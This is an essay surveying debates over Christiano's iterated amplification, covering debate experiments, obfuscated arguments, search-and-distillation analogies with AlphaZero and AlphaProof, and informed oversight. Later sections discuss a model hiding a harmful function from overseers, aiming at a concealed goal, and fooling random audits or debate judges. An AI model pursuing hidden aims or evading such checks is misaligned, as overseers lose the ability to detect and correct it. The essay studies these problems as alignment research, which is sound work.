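The reply about formalising works well for calculus that somebody has already written down. The rules for derivatives fit on a page, and a large enough group of pupils could apply them to any function. The reply is much weaker at explaining where the rules would come from, since mathematicians worked with the ideas of calculus long before anyone stated them precisely. A group that starts from algebra could search for useful definitions, but if a discovery takes 20 steps with ten plausible choices at each, there are 10^20 paths to try. The group needs some sense of which paths are promising. Distillation might supply it by learning from earlier successes, provided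 the search produces some.

### When the work is too big to hand over

Another argument in the thread concerned the working state of a problem, meaning everything a person has in mind halfway through, including the current idea, failed ideas, and hunches about where to go next. Sometimes this state is compact. The simplex algorithm, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, keeps everything it needs in one table, so a new person could do each step and pass the table on. The commenter expected science and engineering to be different. A scientist might spend a whole week absorbing the earlier work and leave before adding anything, and the next scientist would do the same.

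Christiano again proposed distributing the state over many people, though he called it an open question whether that works. He asked for examples of states that could not be divided this way. He also said that waste inside the amplified group matters less than it seems. If two branches of the tree need each other's results, one can run the other again from the start. This would take an absurd amount of work in a real tree of people, but training runs only a few members at a time, and the distilled network replaces the rest.

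Vaniver (2019), in a LessWrong post about Christiano's approach, gave a more practical version of the objection. A member who can write at most a page will never produce a 300-page set of instructions. The group can join many pages together, but then nobody has read the whole and errors can go unnoticed. Similarly, an engineer designing a car sketches every part, learns from the engine what the frame has to carry, and goes back to change the frame. Such revision is awkward in a tree where questions go down and answers come up. Shared notes would help, but Vaniver thought they would weaken a safety feature of the scheme, which is that an operator can read every message between members and see what it is for.

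Vaniver raised a further difficulty that applies directly to new concepts, because a new concept changes how people divide up problems. A group that has discovered curvature will ask different questions about a failing network than a group that knows only slopes. Its helpers must all switch to the new strategy together, since two strategies that are sensible separately may not work when mixed. The group could describe the new strategy in the text of each question, but helpers who follow any strategy they find in a question are easy to attack, because a hostile message could give them a strategy too.

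The group also has to decide whether the new way of dividing problems is better. Anybody can check an estimate of how many golf balls fit in an airliner by filling one, but it is much harder to check which style of thinking produces the best estimates. The group may reject good ideas if it judges a new style by the standards of the old one, or approve bad ideas if it judges the new style by its own standards. Vaniver concluded that the system takes a gamble each time its way of thinking changes substantially. This seems to me the most serious difficulty for invention, because dividing the work more finely doesn't help solve it.

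### The tests

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, had a weak intuition that many important tasks can't be split up, but was optimistic that experiments would settle the question. Christiano thought there was a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break a task like designing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces without acting as transistors. If so, he hoped to have good demonstrations within one to two years.

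He did not expect complete demonstrations of hard tasks, because they would need far too many people. Instead, ordinary people would replace most of the tree by answering sub-questions directly. A sceptic could then pick any of those answers and ask to see it worked out in small steps.

Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to divide up reasoning, tried a simpler arrangement called relay programming. Programmers took turns working on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes each, then passed the code and some notes to someone who had not seen the problem. Some relays produced correct solutions and others did not. So people can sometimes hand over a half-finished problem in writing, which counts against the strongest form of the argument from working state. But the programmers already had years of training, and the problems required known techniques.

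Beth Barnes and Christiano, then both at OpenAI, came closer to the demonstration Christiano had described. Their *Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020) reported on debates about conceptual physics questions. As in the game about a hidden image, the dispute narrowed to smaller and smaller claims. Here the judge did not know enough physics to decide alone, and the opponent chose which claim to dispute at each stage, so the judge saw only one path through the argument, as the sceptic would in Christiano's plan.

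In early versions, dishonest debaters did well by being vague. They could use a word like "force" in one sense to defend one claim and in another sense to defend the next. Barnes and Christiano responded with a rule called cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has not seen the later arguments, so it can't adjust its meaning to suit them. The rule suits AI debaters because they are easy to copy.

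In 2020 a commenter on *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* asked whether the promised demonstrations existed. Christiano said he thought they did not. He saw reasonable progress on the physics questions, which he considered easier than Hessian-free optimization, and said that enough progress there would satisfy the spirit of his prediction. But he admitted that progress was much slower than he had hoped. He had changed his mind mostly about people, institutions and getting things done, and accepted that others might draw different conclusions. He invited the commenter to check again in a year and to count a lack of improvement as further evidence.

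### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In December 2020, Barnes described a more basic difficulty in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a mistake without knowing where the mistake is. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to point to the faulty step.

For example, suppose N is the product of two enormous primes, and a debater claims that N is prime. The debater divides the possible smaller factors into a thousand ranges and claims that each range contains no factor of N. Exactly one of these claims is false. The opponent can learn from a quick test that N is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, so the opponent has to guess which claim to dispute and will be wrong 999 times in 1,000. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the dishonest debater doesn't know which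 claim is false either.

In this case the honest debater could explain the quick test to the judge, but many experts have no such test to explain. A physicist may know from long experience that a proposed machine can't work, yet be unable to say which line of a 50-page design is wrong. That knowledge is a learned concept in the sense used here, and it carries no weight in the debate. The judge also can't reject every long argument in which nobody finds a mistake, because a correct one would look the same to the judge.

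This matters for Hessian-free optimization because inventing it through many small steps would produce this kind of argument. Even if a group of pupils came up with the method, they would have to judge a justification with a vast number of steps, any of which could contain an error or a trick.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, gives a probability for each instead of having to name the false one. The prover then challenges an estimate as too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that smaller claim. An estimator that suspects a mistake somewhere can spread its doubt over many claims.

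They proved that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The most important condition is stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the conclusion. A plain chain of a thousand claims fails this condition. If each claim is independent of the others and has a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%. The result therefore covers arguments in which several lines of evidence support the same conclusion. It also applies only to checking arguments that an AI has already produced, so whether a group of weak members could have found them remains an open question.

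### A million steps, and an invention

There is now very strong evidence that language models can carry out a known method in small steps. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In each call, the model received the current position and chose one move.

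A model that is right 99% of the time would probably make a mistake within the first hundred moves. Meyerson and colleagues asked for each move repeatedly until one answer led the others by a fixed number of votes, and they threw out answers whose form suggested confusion. If a model gives the right answer with probability p and all its wrong answers agree, the chance that the wrong one wins is 1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))^k), where k is the required lead. For p = 99%, a lead of three gives about one error per million moves, and a lead of four gives about a 1% chance of any error in the whole run. This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent, because voting can't correct an error that the model makes every time.

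The system finished the puzzle without a mistake, so splitting a task very finely does not necessarily make it unreliable. But someone outside the system had already understood the puzzle, and the prompt told the models which strategy to follow. This let each call do the work of a clerk in Yudkowsky's bureaucracy extremely well.

AI systems have also invented new methods since 2018, something Christiano then considered far out of reach. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, runs and automatically scores each version, and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a well-known method from 1969 needs 49. Its approach is close to the one Christiano suggested for creative insight, which was to generate many proposals and check each one reliably.

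It supports his view that search can replace a flash of inspiration, at least where a computer can score the results. It is much weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's pupils, because the models behind AlphaEvolve had already learned calculus, linear algebra and much of computer science by gradient descent on human writing. A fair test of the original challenge would use helpers whose training included no calculus, and check whether a large group of them could work it out and then explain it to one another.

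## Searching for strings and playing Go: turning slow search into fast judgement

Inventors have hunches about which of the many possible paths are promising. In the comments under *Prize for probable problems*, Wei Dai asked whether iterated amplification could reproduce creative insight, where someone thinks about a problem for hours or years and a new solution suddenly comes to mind. Wei Dai guessed that the brain tries different framings of the problem and uses them, along with other rules of thumb, to search only part of the space of solutions. People can't pass on rules of thumb they can't observe in themselves, whereas a reinforcement learner develops its own.

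Christiano replied that if a reinforcement learner can learn to be creative, a system amplified from a small core of reasoning can too. If safety didn't matter, the group could do the searching itself. He thought the hard part was searching without also selecting for something harmful. Wei Dai didn't understand this, because each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the number of possible solutions. A group that searched them all would be hopelessly slow, and a reinforcement learner presumably wouldn't be.

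Christiano answered that AlphaZero has the same problem and gets around it. It searches a small part of the possibilities, trains a fast network to imitate the result, and then searches again, using the network to evaluate the positions where the search stops. The slow search is mostly a way to produce training examples. Similarly, the group in iterated amplification can be slow as long as the network that imitates it is fast. The network may then learn intuitive judgements that nobody in the group could have put into words.

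### Go and Hex

Christiano first made this comparison in October 2017, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, plays the board game Go, which has too many possible continuations for any computer to examine. Its network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.

Before each move, the program runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search. Each step follows a promising line of play a little further, uses the network to estimate who is ahead there, and updates the scores of the moves that led to that position. The program then usually plays the move that the search tried most often. Training brings the network's initial guess about which move to play closer to the search's choice, and its estimate of who is ahead closer to the actual result of the game. The next search starts from better guesses,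 so it finds better moves.

In the terms of iterated amplification, the network is A, the search is Amplify and the training is Distill. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and no human games. According to Google DeepMind (2017), it later won by 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the paper that introduced AlphaZero, states that AlphaGo Zero's knowledge of Go was in its network, which was trained only by reinforcement learning.

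Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, used the same loop for Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. They ran a search that simulated 10,000 games before every move, and trained a network on its choices in 400,000 positions. The network then played against the search, choosing each move in a single pass, and won 87 of 162 games, so it played about as well as the search.

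Next they used the network to guide the search, which scored each possible move like this:

score = average result + c√(log N / n) + 100p/(n + 1)

N is how often the search has reached the position, n is how often it has tried this move from there, p is the probability the network gives the move, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, the second favours moves the search has rarely tried, and the third favours moves to which the network gives a high probability. For a move with p = 30%, the third term is 3 after nine tries, far more than the average result, which is at most 1. After 99 tries it is 0.3. The network therefore strongly influences which moves the search tries first, and the results of the simulated games can outweigh that influence later.

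The guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one. Consulting the network made the search about twice as slow, but the extra time doesn't explain the result, since doubling the number of simulations in a plain search gave it a win rate of only 56%.

Anthony and colleagues also found that how well the network plays depends on what it imitates. One network learned only which move the search finally chose, and another learned how often the search had tried each move. They predicted the final choice about equally well, but the second was stronger by 50 Elo points, enough to win about 57% of games between them. It had learned to tell serious mistakes from minor ones. A designer of an amplified group might similarly want to record how close the group came to giving other answers.

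### Ten bits at a time

William Saunders, commenting as William_S, explained how the same loop could speed up a search for a string of 0s and 1s that passes a test. Wei Dai wrote the test as F(s, t) = 1, where s is the string, t describes the particular problem and F is a fixed rule. For example, t might list the weights of several parcels and a total weight to reach. Each bit of s represents whether one parcel is loaded, and F(s, t) = 1 if the loaded parcels add up to exactly that total.

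With ten parcels there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible strings, and a slow group can check them all. Distillation trains a network on many such problems until it can find the answer in one call. With 20 parcels there are 1,048,576 strings, but the group no longer has to check each one. For each of the 1,024 ways of loading the first ten parcels, it can subtract the weight of the loaded parcels from the total and use the network to solve the remaining ten-parcel problem. This takes at most 1,024 calls.

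Distilling those answers gives a network that handles 20 parcels in one call, and the group can then solve a problem with 30. After nine such rounds, the process reaches 100 parcels, still using no more than 1,024 calls for each problem. A direct search might have to check about 10^30 strings.

But each round of distillation has to train the network to do in one call what previously took 1,024. This is possible only if the problems contain some pattern that makes them easier than they look. Saunders mentioned cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that a nearly correct guess looks no better than any other wrong one, so no amount of practice at short problems would help with long ones. Saunders set this case aside because people can't solve it either, and Christiano was willing to accept amplification failing wherever a reinforcement learner would also fail.

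When there is a pattern, the developer does the searches during training and gets a network that takes no more compute to run than one trained directly by the same algorithm. Saunders thought the training could also take less compute than a single full search of the longest problems, if distillation worked well enough.

### A hunch the group can't use

Wei Dai replied with a pattern that the network could learn but the group couldn't use. Suppose t is also a string of 0s and 1s, and the first bit of the solution is almost always the *parity* of t, which is 1 if t contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. If t is 1011, the solution probably starts with 1. A network that learns this from ten-bit problems can start with the strings that begin with the predicted bit, so it usually checks 512 at most.

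Now a copy of that network has to coordinate the search for an 11-bit solution. It asks one helper to find a solution that starts with 0 and another to find one that starts with 1. Both questions already fix the first bit, so the helpers gain nothing from being able to guess it. Each has 1,024 strings to check, for a total of 2,048. A coordinator that could use the pattern would have asked only the more promising question. The coordinator's own weights encode the pattern, but the coordinator can't read them.

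Saunders proposed that the group also ask how likely the search is to succeed if the string starts a certain way. The network can learn to answer this from the group's records of which searches succeeded. The coordinator asks about 0 and about 1, then searches the more likely half first. AlphaGo Zero uses its estimate of who will win for the same purpose.

If the better-looking half contains the solution 95% of the time, and each half takes 1,024 checks, searching that half first takes about 1,075 checks on average. Starting with a random half would take 1,536. The worst case is still 2,048, because when the estimate is wrong, the group has to search both halves. Saunders acknowledged that the repair improves only the average.

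The benefit can be much larger when the estimates are good for every bit. With perfect estimates, the group could build a 20-bit string by asking two questions per bit, or 40 questions. If the estimates lead it to the right choice 95% of the time, independently for each bit, the group gets all 20 bits right on the first attempt only about 36% of the time. Otherwise it has to go back and try other branches.

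Wei Dai answered that this works only if the designers know what form the useful hunches will take. The network might instead have learned a procedure G that turns t into an ordered list of complete guesses to check. When asked about the first bit, the network could run G and report how many of the guesses start with 0. But this is a clumsy way to use G, because the group would be rebuilding bit by bit an answer that the network could have given all at once.

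Saunders thought the group could do without some hunches, as long as it kept enough to search a little deeper in each round. Variations on the question about partial solutions might provide much of what it needed. The first AlphaGo learned to predict human experts' moves. It probably missed some of what they knew, but it learned enough to guide a search that played better. Saunders also hoped that a network able to run G on short problems might apply it to longer ones. Simple reinforcement learners were bad at this in 2018, so there could be a period when an unsafe system solved problems that a safe one couldn't.

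Saunders wasn't sure these answers solved the whole problem, and suggested looking for a task that people can do but where their hunches don't carry over from small cases to large ones. Without such a task, it is hard to say how much the objection matters. The objection does show that training a fast network isn't enough, since the group must also ask questions that draw on what the network has learned.

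Saunders also raised a safety concern. He suspected that human creativity is usually harmless because people's rules of thumb steer them towards sensible ideas, and because people can't search very far. A group that searched everything would have neither protection, so it could be unsafe if it judged solutions imperfectly. As Saunders understood Christiano's approach, the group would use the rules of thumb that people can state, limit the search and accept worse solutions. Wei Dai doubted that this could compete with an AI that a developer "raises" in a series of ever more complex virtual worlds, where it develops its own ways of searching.

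### Somebody has to win

Yudkowsky had a different objection to Go as a model for amplification. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he argued that the program keeps aiming to win because the rules of Go determine exactly who has won. The network can misjudge a position, but the game eventually ends and training corrects the mistake.

He then described a Go program without this advantage. Its network repeatedly updates an internal state, and its moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. A developer trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 updates, runs another 200 updates from there, trains a network to jump to that new state, and so on. The process uses no outside feedback on whether the moves are good.

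If the original network would have stopped improving after 500 updates, distillation produces a network that reaches the same level of skill sooner but doesn't exceed it. Yudkowsky said the only measure of the network's performance is its own settled judgement.

In the comments under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano accepted much of this, agreeing that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable. Another commenter asked whether amplification isn't grounded too, because the people at the bottom of the tree have no helpers to consult. The reply was that Go still has an advantage during the search. Somebody wins a simulated game even if both players move at random, so the program gets reliable information from the start. A helper that answers questions at random gives the group no information.

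A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* suggested testing how much this matters. In AlphaZero, a fixed calculation always determines the result correctly from the whole board. An experimenter could replace it with a judge shown only the parts of the board that the network selects, and see whether training still converges on good play. The judge's position would then be much closer to that of a human overseer who depends on AI helpers.

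For Christiano's reply to work, the slow group must find better answers than its helpers would give alone, and something must keep those answers accurate. The network then has to learn the improvement in a form that helps with the next round's questions. If all this happens, the objection is much weaker, because the group only has to be able to reach the right answers slowly, and nobody in it has to hold or state the concept that the network learns.

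But the group can't reach every answer by thinking. The best move in any Go position follows from the rules, so a long enough search would find it. The network's judgements are a fast substitute for that search. No such search would find the French word *bredouille*. The loop can produce fast judgements that replace long reasoning, but it needs outside data to make judgements about the world.

Distillation also has to be safe, which may limit the training methods a developer can use. In 2017 Christiano thought there was a very good chance, "perhaps as high as 50%", that his basic strategy could eventually train safe versions of the best reinforcement learners of a certain type. A commenter under his post on AlphaGo Zero was much less hopeful about a version that distils only by safe forms of supervised learning. The commenter gave a 5% chance that building a safe AGI this way would take at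 most twice as long as building an unsafe one, a 30% chance of at most ten times as long, and a 60% chance of at most a hundred times as long. These were guesses, and the commenter knew of no strong evidence either way.

### Five tasks with no score

The lack of an outside score partly motivated the experiments that Christiano and colleagues published in October 2018. Their network learned five tasks, including following lists, without ever seeing a correct answer to a full question. The group got exact answers only to the smallest questions, such as where a single step leads. A short program stood in for the human, and the table shows how it split each task.

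| Task | How the program splits it | Times the program was consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a list for many steps | Take half the steps, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable defined from two others | Find those two values, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Find the label shared by a group of connected points | Move to a point nearer the labelled one and ask again | 20,000 |
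| Find the shortest route between two points | Find the first step, then ask how far it is from there | 24,000 |
| Add up the values of all strings that match a pattern | Set the first unknown bit to 0, then to 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

The last task closely resembles Saunders's string search. The pattern 0\*\*1\*\* has four unknown bits, so it matches 16 strings. The program calls the network to get the sums over 00\*1\*\* and 01\*1\*\*, which match eight strings each. If those sums are 2 and −1, the total is 1. Once the network has learned to handle three unknown bits, the program needs only two calls to handle a pattern with four.

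The route task is directly relevant to Yudkowsky's example because the network's estimates decide which answer is better. To find the first step of a route, the program collects two suggestions, either from the network or by picking a neighbouring point at random. It checks that each is next to the starting point, uses the network to estimate how far each is from the destination, and keeps the one with the shorter estimate. At first these estimates are worthless. But the program can check whether two points are directly connected, which gives the network correct answers for distances of one. The network can then learn distances of two from those, and so on.

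The network learned these tasks almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. So a loop can evidently improve without any score for its final answers if it has exact answers to small questions and a sound way to combine them, both of which Yudkowsky's Go network lacked.

Christiano and colleagues also tracked how mistakes build up. The network was always somewhat less accurate than the group it imitated. The group did slightly worse on each new level of difficulty than the network had on the level below, because it needed several correct answers at once. The losses stayed small in these tasks, which had only a few levels.

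Consulting the program so rarely saves the expert's time, but it doesn't mean the network learned from less data. A second network learned to imitate how the program split questions and then produced most of the training examples. The main network needed somewhat more training steps than it would have if trained on correct answers.

The comparison couldn't have revealed the gap that worried Wei Dai. The lists, graphs and functions were random, so the only thing to learn from them was how to do the task, and the program already contained a correct method for that. Direct training therefore couldn't find a useful concept that the program lacked. Data from the world, such as French sentences or medical records, contain many regularities that nobody has written into a program. A test of the objection would have to compare what each method learns from data like that.

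### AlphaProof

Mathematical proof lies somewhere between Go and ordinary life. It takes creative insight, but a computer can check the result. In 2018 a commenter on *Prize for probable problems* expected amplification to be harmless in areas where checking is this easy. The commenter thought it was "entirely infeasible" at the time to use machine learning for theorem proving, because so few of the possible steps are useful.

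Six years later, AlphaProof did this with the loop that Christiano had pointed to. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), one network translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A second network suggested steps while a search based on AlphaZero looked for a proof or a disproof. The second network then trained on each proof that passed Lean's check, which made it better at suggesting steps for harder problems. The team published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

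At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

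Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who helped score the solutions, was very impressed that the program could come up with a "non-obvious construction". This is close to what Wei Dai meant by creative insight. No one had told the program where such a construction might come from, and its designers didn't have to examine their own hunches to build the program.

AlphaProof also has a way to deal with hunches that don't carry over to new problems. When it can't prove something, it generates many variations of that problem and trains on them. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) contrasts this with AlphaProof's general training, which drew on 80 million formal problems. Saunders hoped that hunches from easy problems would help with hard ones, but AlphaProof can use extra computation to develop new hunches from problems close to the one it is trying to solve. Each difficult answer then takes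 a lot of computation, which sacrifices some of the speed that distillation was supposed to provide.

More recent systems need less computing power and are easier to study. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a small prover similar to AlphaProof, built with less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It splits a proof whenever a step leaves several things to prove, so in a proof by induction it can work on the first case and the general step separately. One part of its output suggests steps, and another estimates how long the rest of the proof will be. With up to 16 attempts per problem, it proved 50.8% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a collection from olympiads and undergraduate courses.

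*Reap* (November 2026) is a prover that runs the whole search inside Lean. It scores a step by taking the network's estimate for the resulting position and subtracting one for the step itself. A step that leaves about five more to go scores −6, and one that leaves about two scores −3, so the search ranks the second higher. This estimate serves the same purpose as Saunders's question about partial solutions, but it predicts how much effort remains instead of how likely success is.

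Large language models have overtaken these small provers. Kripner and Straka report that Seed-Prover, which writes proofs as text and relies heavily on Lean's feedback, solved 99.6% of the same test. They don't conclude that step-by-step search is obsolete, because nobody has compared the two approaches with equal computation. Both kinds of system have an exact check to learn from, which is what matters for Christiano's reply.

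The provers are weaker evidence than AlphaGo Zero in another respect, because they didn't start from scratch. AlphaProof began with a language model that had already learned from text. NanoProof learned from ten billion tokens (words or parts of words), mostly about mathematics, and then from 258,000 steps in proofs that people had written. Some of the provers' fast judgement therefore came from ordinary training on human work. They show that search and distillation can greatly improve such judgement, but not that search and distillation could have produced it without that training.

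Even an exact check can let errors through. Kripner and Straka found that their interface to Lean had accepted some invalid proofs, so they now check every finished proof again by exporting it as separate Lean code. The risk is greater for a system that learns from whatever passes the check, because an invalid proof that passes becomes an example to imitate. In mathematics, a second program can usually catch such a proof, but an overseer judging a plan or a piece of advice has no such program.

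## A Rubik's Cube program with a hidden function: what the overseer has to know

Even an exact check covers only the property it was written for. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky imagines asking an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can run the program on thousands of scrambled cubes, confirm that it solves them and count its moves. But the program might also use the computer's memory in a way that sends out mobile-phone signals, and no test of cube-solving would reveal this.

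Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. X is the easily tested property, here solving the cube, and the user wants a program that does only X, with no hidden function Y. A developer can reward X with a simple formula, such as the share of cubes solved minus a small penalty for each move. Two programs that both solve 99% of cubes in 22 moves get the same score even if one also sends signals, so training does nothing to remove the extra function.

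No such formula exists for "only X". A careless team can start training at once, without solving the new research problems that a careful team has to solve first. Yudkowsky didn't think these problems were unsolvable, but he found it very plausible that such difficulties would add two years to a safe project.

Christiano described the cause slightly differently. Training that rewards only X may produce a model that aims at Y and does X because training rewards X. The model's actions then serve both X and Y.

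This turns the objection about learned concepts into an objection about safety. Someone who has never heard of radio could read every line of the cube program and notice only that it uses memory in an odd order. They would need the concept of a radio signal to see what that order is for. If gradient descent gives a model many concepts that its overseers lack, they may approve actions without knowing what the actions do.

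Yudkowsky thought exact imitation would avoid the problem, and this idea interested him most in Christiano's work. A perfect copy of a trustworthy programmer would add a hidden function only if the programmer would. But copying someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. Yudkowsky thought it would be easier to build a Go program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese master, than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from his. If the copy only has to be good enough to fool a human judge, it may contain any Y that the judge can't detect.

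Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would work, but he thought it implausible and didn't rely on it. He wanted an overseer that could recognise a harmful side effect when shown the action, which he called informed oversight. He also wanted ways to find the rare situations where a model would behave badly, or to prove there were none. He considered both problems hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either.

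### Christiano's answer

*Informed oversight*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in alignment research, describes a strong agent B that oversees a weaker agent A. A produces an action y and receives the reward B(y). U(y) is how good the action really is by B's standards. Rewarding A with B(y) is safe if A can't predict where B(y) differs from U(y).

B may fail at this even though it is smarter than A, because A has information about how it produced the action. Suppose B wants original stories, and A copies one from the million books in its training data. B would have to search all the books to find out whether A copied, whereas A's internal state might show it.

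Christiano's answer starts with an overseer stronger than the model it trains. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu describes amplification as two steps forward and distillation as one step back. Each new model is more capable than the last, but much weaker than the large group of earlier copies that trains it. The group therefore never has to judge a model far more capable than its own members, and its members can work together to examine a suspicious plan in detail.

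Such an examination takes too much work to repeat for every action, so the group examines actions at random and penalises anything subversive very heavily. Suppose a hidden function gains the model one point of reward when nobody checks, and the group checks 1% of actions. If the checks always succeed, any penalty above 99 points means that using the hidden function loses reward on average. If each check takes 100 times as much work as the action, checking 1% of actions doubles the total work, which is still a large burden for a scheme that has to be competitive.

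The overseer also needs access to the model's internal state. Christiano suggested sharing weights between the model and a second network that generates explanations, so that the second network would start with the model's concepts and not have to rediscover them. Zhu adds that the model should learn to answer questions about why it acted, in as much detail as the overseer wants. Zhu compares this to a tax audit, where false accounts tend not to add up.

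A commenter asked how overseers who need an explanation could judge whether it is correct. Zhu had already acknowledged that nothing guarantees honest answers, and said that producing understandable descriptions of any reasoning a model might carry out is a major open problem. A LessWrong entry, *informed oversight*, adds that an overseer has to understand something about how the mind of the system it oversees is built before it can use what it sees there.

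Christiano hoped to guarantee that the amplified group performs well on average and never works against its users. Another commenter pointed out that a group meeting both conditions could still overlook a harmful aim in the model it trains for the next round. The argument therefore also needs a guarantee that the group can detect such aims. A small difference in ability between the group and the model makes this more plausible but doesn't prove it.

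Finally, Christiano expected harmful plans to contain reasoning that the group could break into smaller parts. If a model sends radio signals on purpose, some part of its computation must connect its memory use to the signals, and the signals to whatever they achieve. An explanation could present these connections to the group one at a time. This wouldn't cover side effects that the model failed to predict, but such accidents are a different problem from a hidden aim.

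Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could tell whether a decision was designed to cause a catastrophe, however long they studied it. In the discussion under the FAQ, Christiano said he hoped that if a model could learn how to cause a catastrophe, explaining how it would do so would not be much harder. He granted that explaining this involves hard steps, especially to "open up some complex model that our AI formed of the world" to show why an action would be catastrophic.

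Yudkowsky also argued that anyone able to inspect reasoning this well could use the same knowledge to build a safe AI directly. Christiano disagreed, because an inspector might know which ways of thinking are safe without knowing which are effective. The inspector would still need to use training to find the effective ones.

### Knowing everything the model knows

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to define what an overseer must know. He proposed that a question-answering system A should be better informed than any simple enough computation C. We can find out what A believes by asking it, but C might be a network that can't answer questions, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of inferring C's beliefs from its behaviour. For example, if a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 but would have output 0 if that number were not prime, we can say the program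 "knows" the number is prime.

Being better informed can't mean being more accurate about everything, because even learning a true fact will move some beliefs in the wrong direction. Christiano therefore defines *epistemic dominance* from the viewpoint of an observer. Let E¹ be the overseer's expectations, E² the model's and E the observer's. E¹ dominates E² if, for every quantity X (within some limits) and every simple fact Φ about the two sets of expectations,

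E[X | Φ(E¹, E²)] = E[E¹[X] | Φ(E¹, E²)]

In words, the observer trusts the overseer's estimate of X whatever else the observer learns about the overseer's and the model's beliefs.

In the cube example, suppose the overseer puts a 2% probability on the program sending signals, while the model's internal state implies 90%. If the overseer dominates the model, an observer who knows both estimates will still say 2%. If the model's estimate moves the observer to 50%, the model has evidence that the overseer lacks, so the overseer doesn't dominate it.

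Christiano calls A *ascription universal* if it dominates every computation C, whichever reasonable method one uses to infer C's beliefs. No fixed system could do this, so A may grow with C, ideally staying only slightly more powerful than C. A practical version could also use C's weights and training data as hints. If A is universal and C proposes a computer with a working backdoor, A will know about the backdoor. C might still fool A by luck, if it acts on an assumption that A has good reason to reject but that turns out to be true.

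The definition fits badly with low-bandwidth oversight. Splitting a task takes away skills like a translator's, so a group of people who see only fragments can't be universal from the translator's point of view. Christiano suggested judging such a group from the viewpoint of someone who lacks the same knowledge, but he saw that it would be hard to say whether that viewpoint was good enough.

A commenter asked why anyone should trust a viewpoint more limited than their own. Christiano replied with the example of an AI that would seem safe to anyone who knew little chemistry. It might still cause a disaster that a chemist would have predicted, but he thought people should be "pretty happy" with that assurance. However, he saw the need for a limited viewpoint as a flaw in his definition, which he expected to change eventually. The commenter's worry seems justified for X-and-only-X, since a hidden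 function is most dangerous in the subjects its overseer knows least about.

Christiano also asked which computations would be hardest to dominate. He was fairly optimistic about a system that designs another system, because an overseer who understands the designer's reasons can use them to understand the design. He worried more about opaque methods that simply work.

One of his examples is a program that predicts whether the stock market will rise. It fills a table with numbers that obey some constraints and maximise a formula, and the number in the top-left corner is the forecast. One could read the number in row i and column j as the probability that facts i and j are both true, which would explain the constraints. For example, if fact i is certain, the number must equal the probability of j alone. But the rows are unlabelled, so nobody knows which facts they stand for.

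A good forecasting record is a reason to trust the top-left number but not the others. To use the rest of the table, the overseer would have to find labels that explain both the constraints and the program's success. Christiano hoped that finding them would not be much harder than finding the program, but called his discussion "pretty speculative". (The guarded diamond, a later and better-known example, involves the same difficulty.)

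### Ramanujan's intuition

Soon afterwards, Zhu asked about a human case in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019). The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan produced nearly 3,900 results, often without being able to say where they came from. He once heard a puzzle about a street of between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1, where the numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction, a kind of nested fraction, that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and when he asked himself which one, it came to mind.

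Checking the answer does not require Ramanujan's gift. On a street of 288 houses, the house is number 204, and the numbers on each side add up to 20,706. Zhu accepted that a group reasoning in explicit steps could verify Ramanujan's results, as mathematicians have done for nearly all of them. But Zhu doubted that the group could reproduce the intuition behind the results, which Zhu understood universality to require. If Zhu was right on both points, HCH would not dominate an AI that proved theorems as Ramanujan did.

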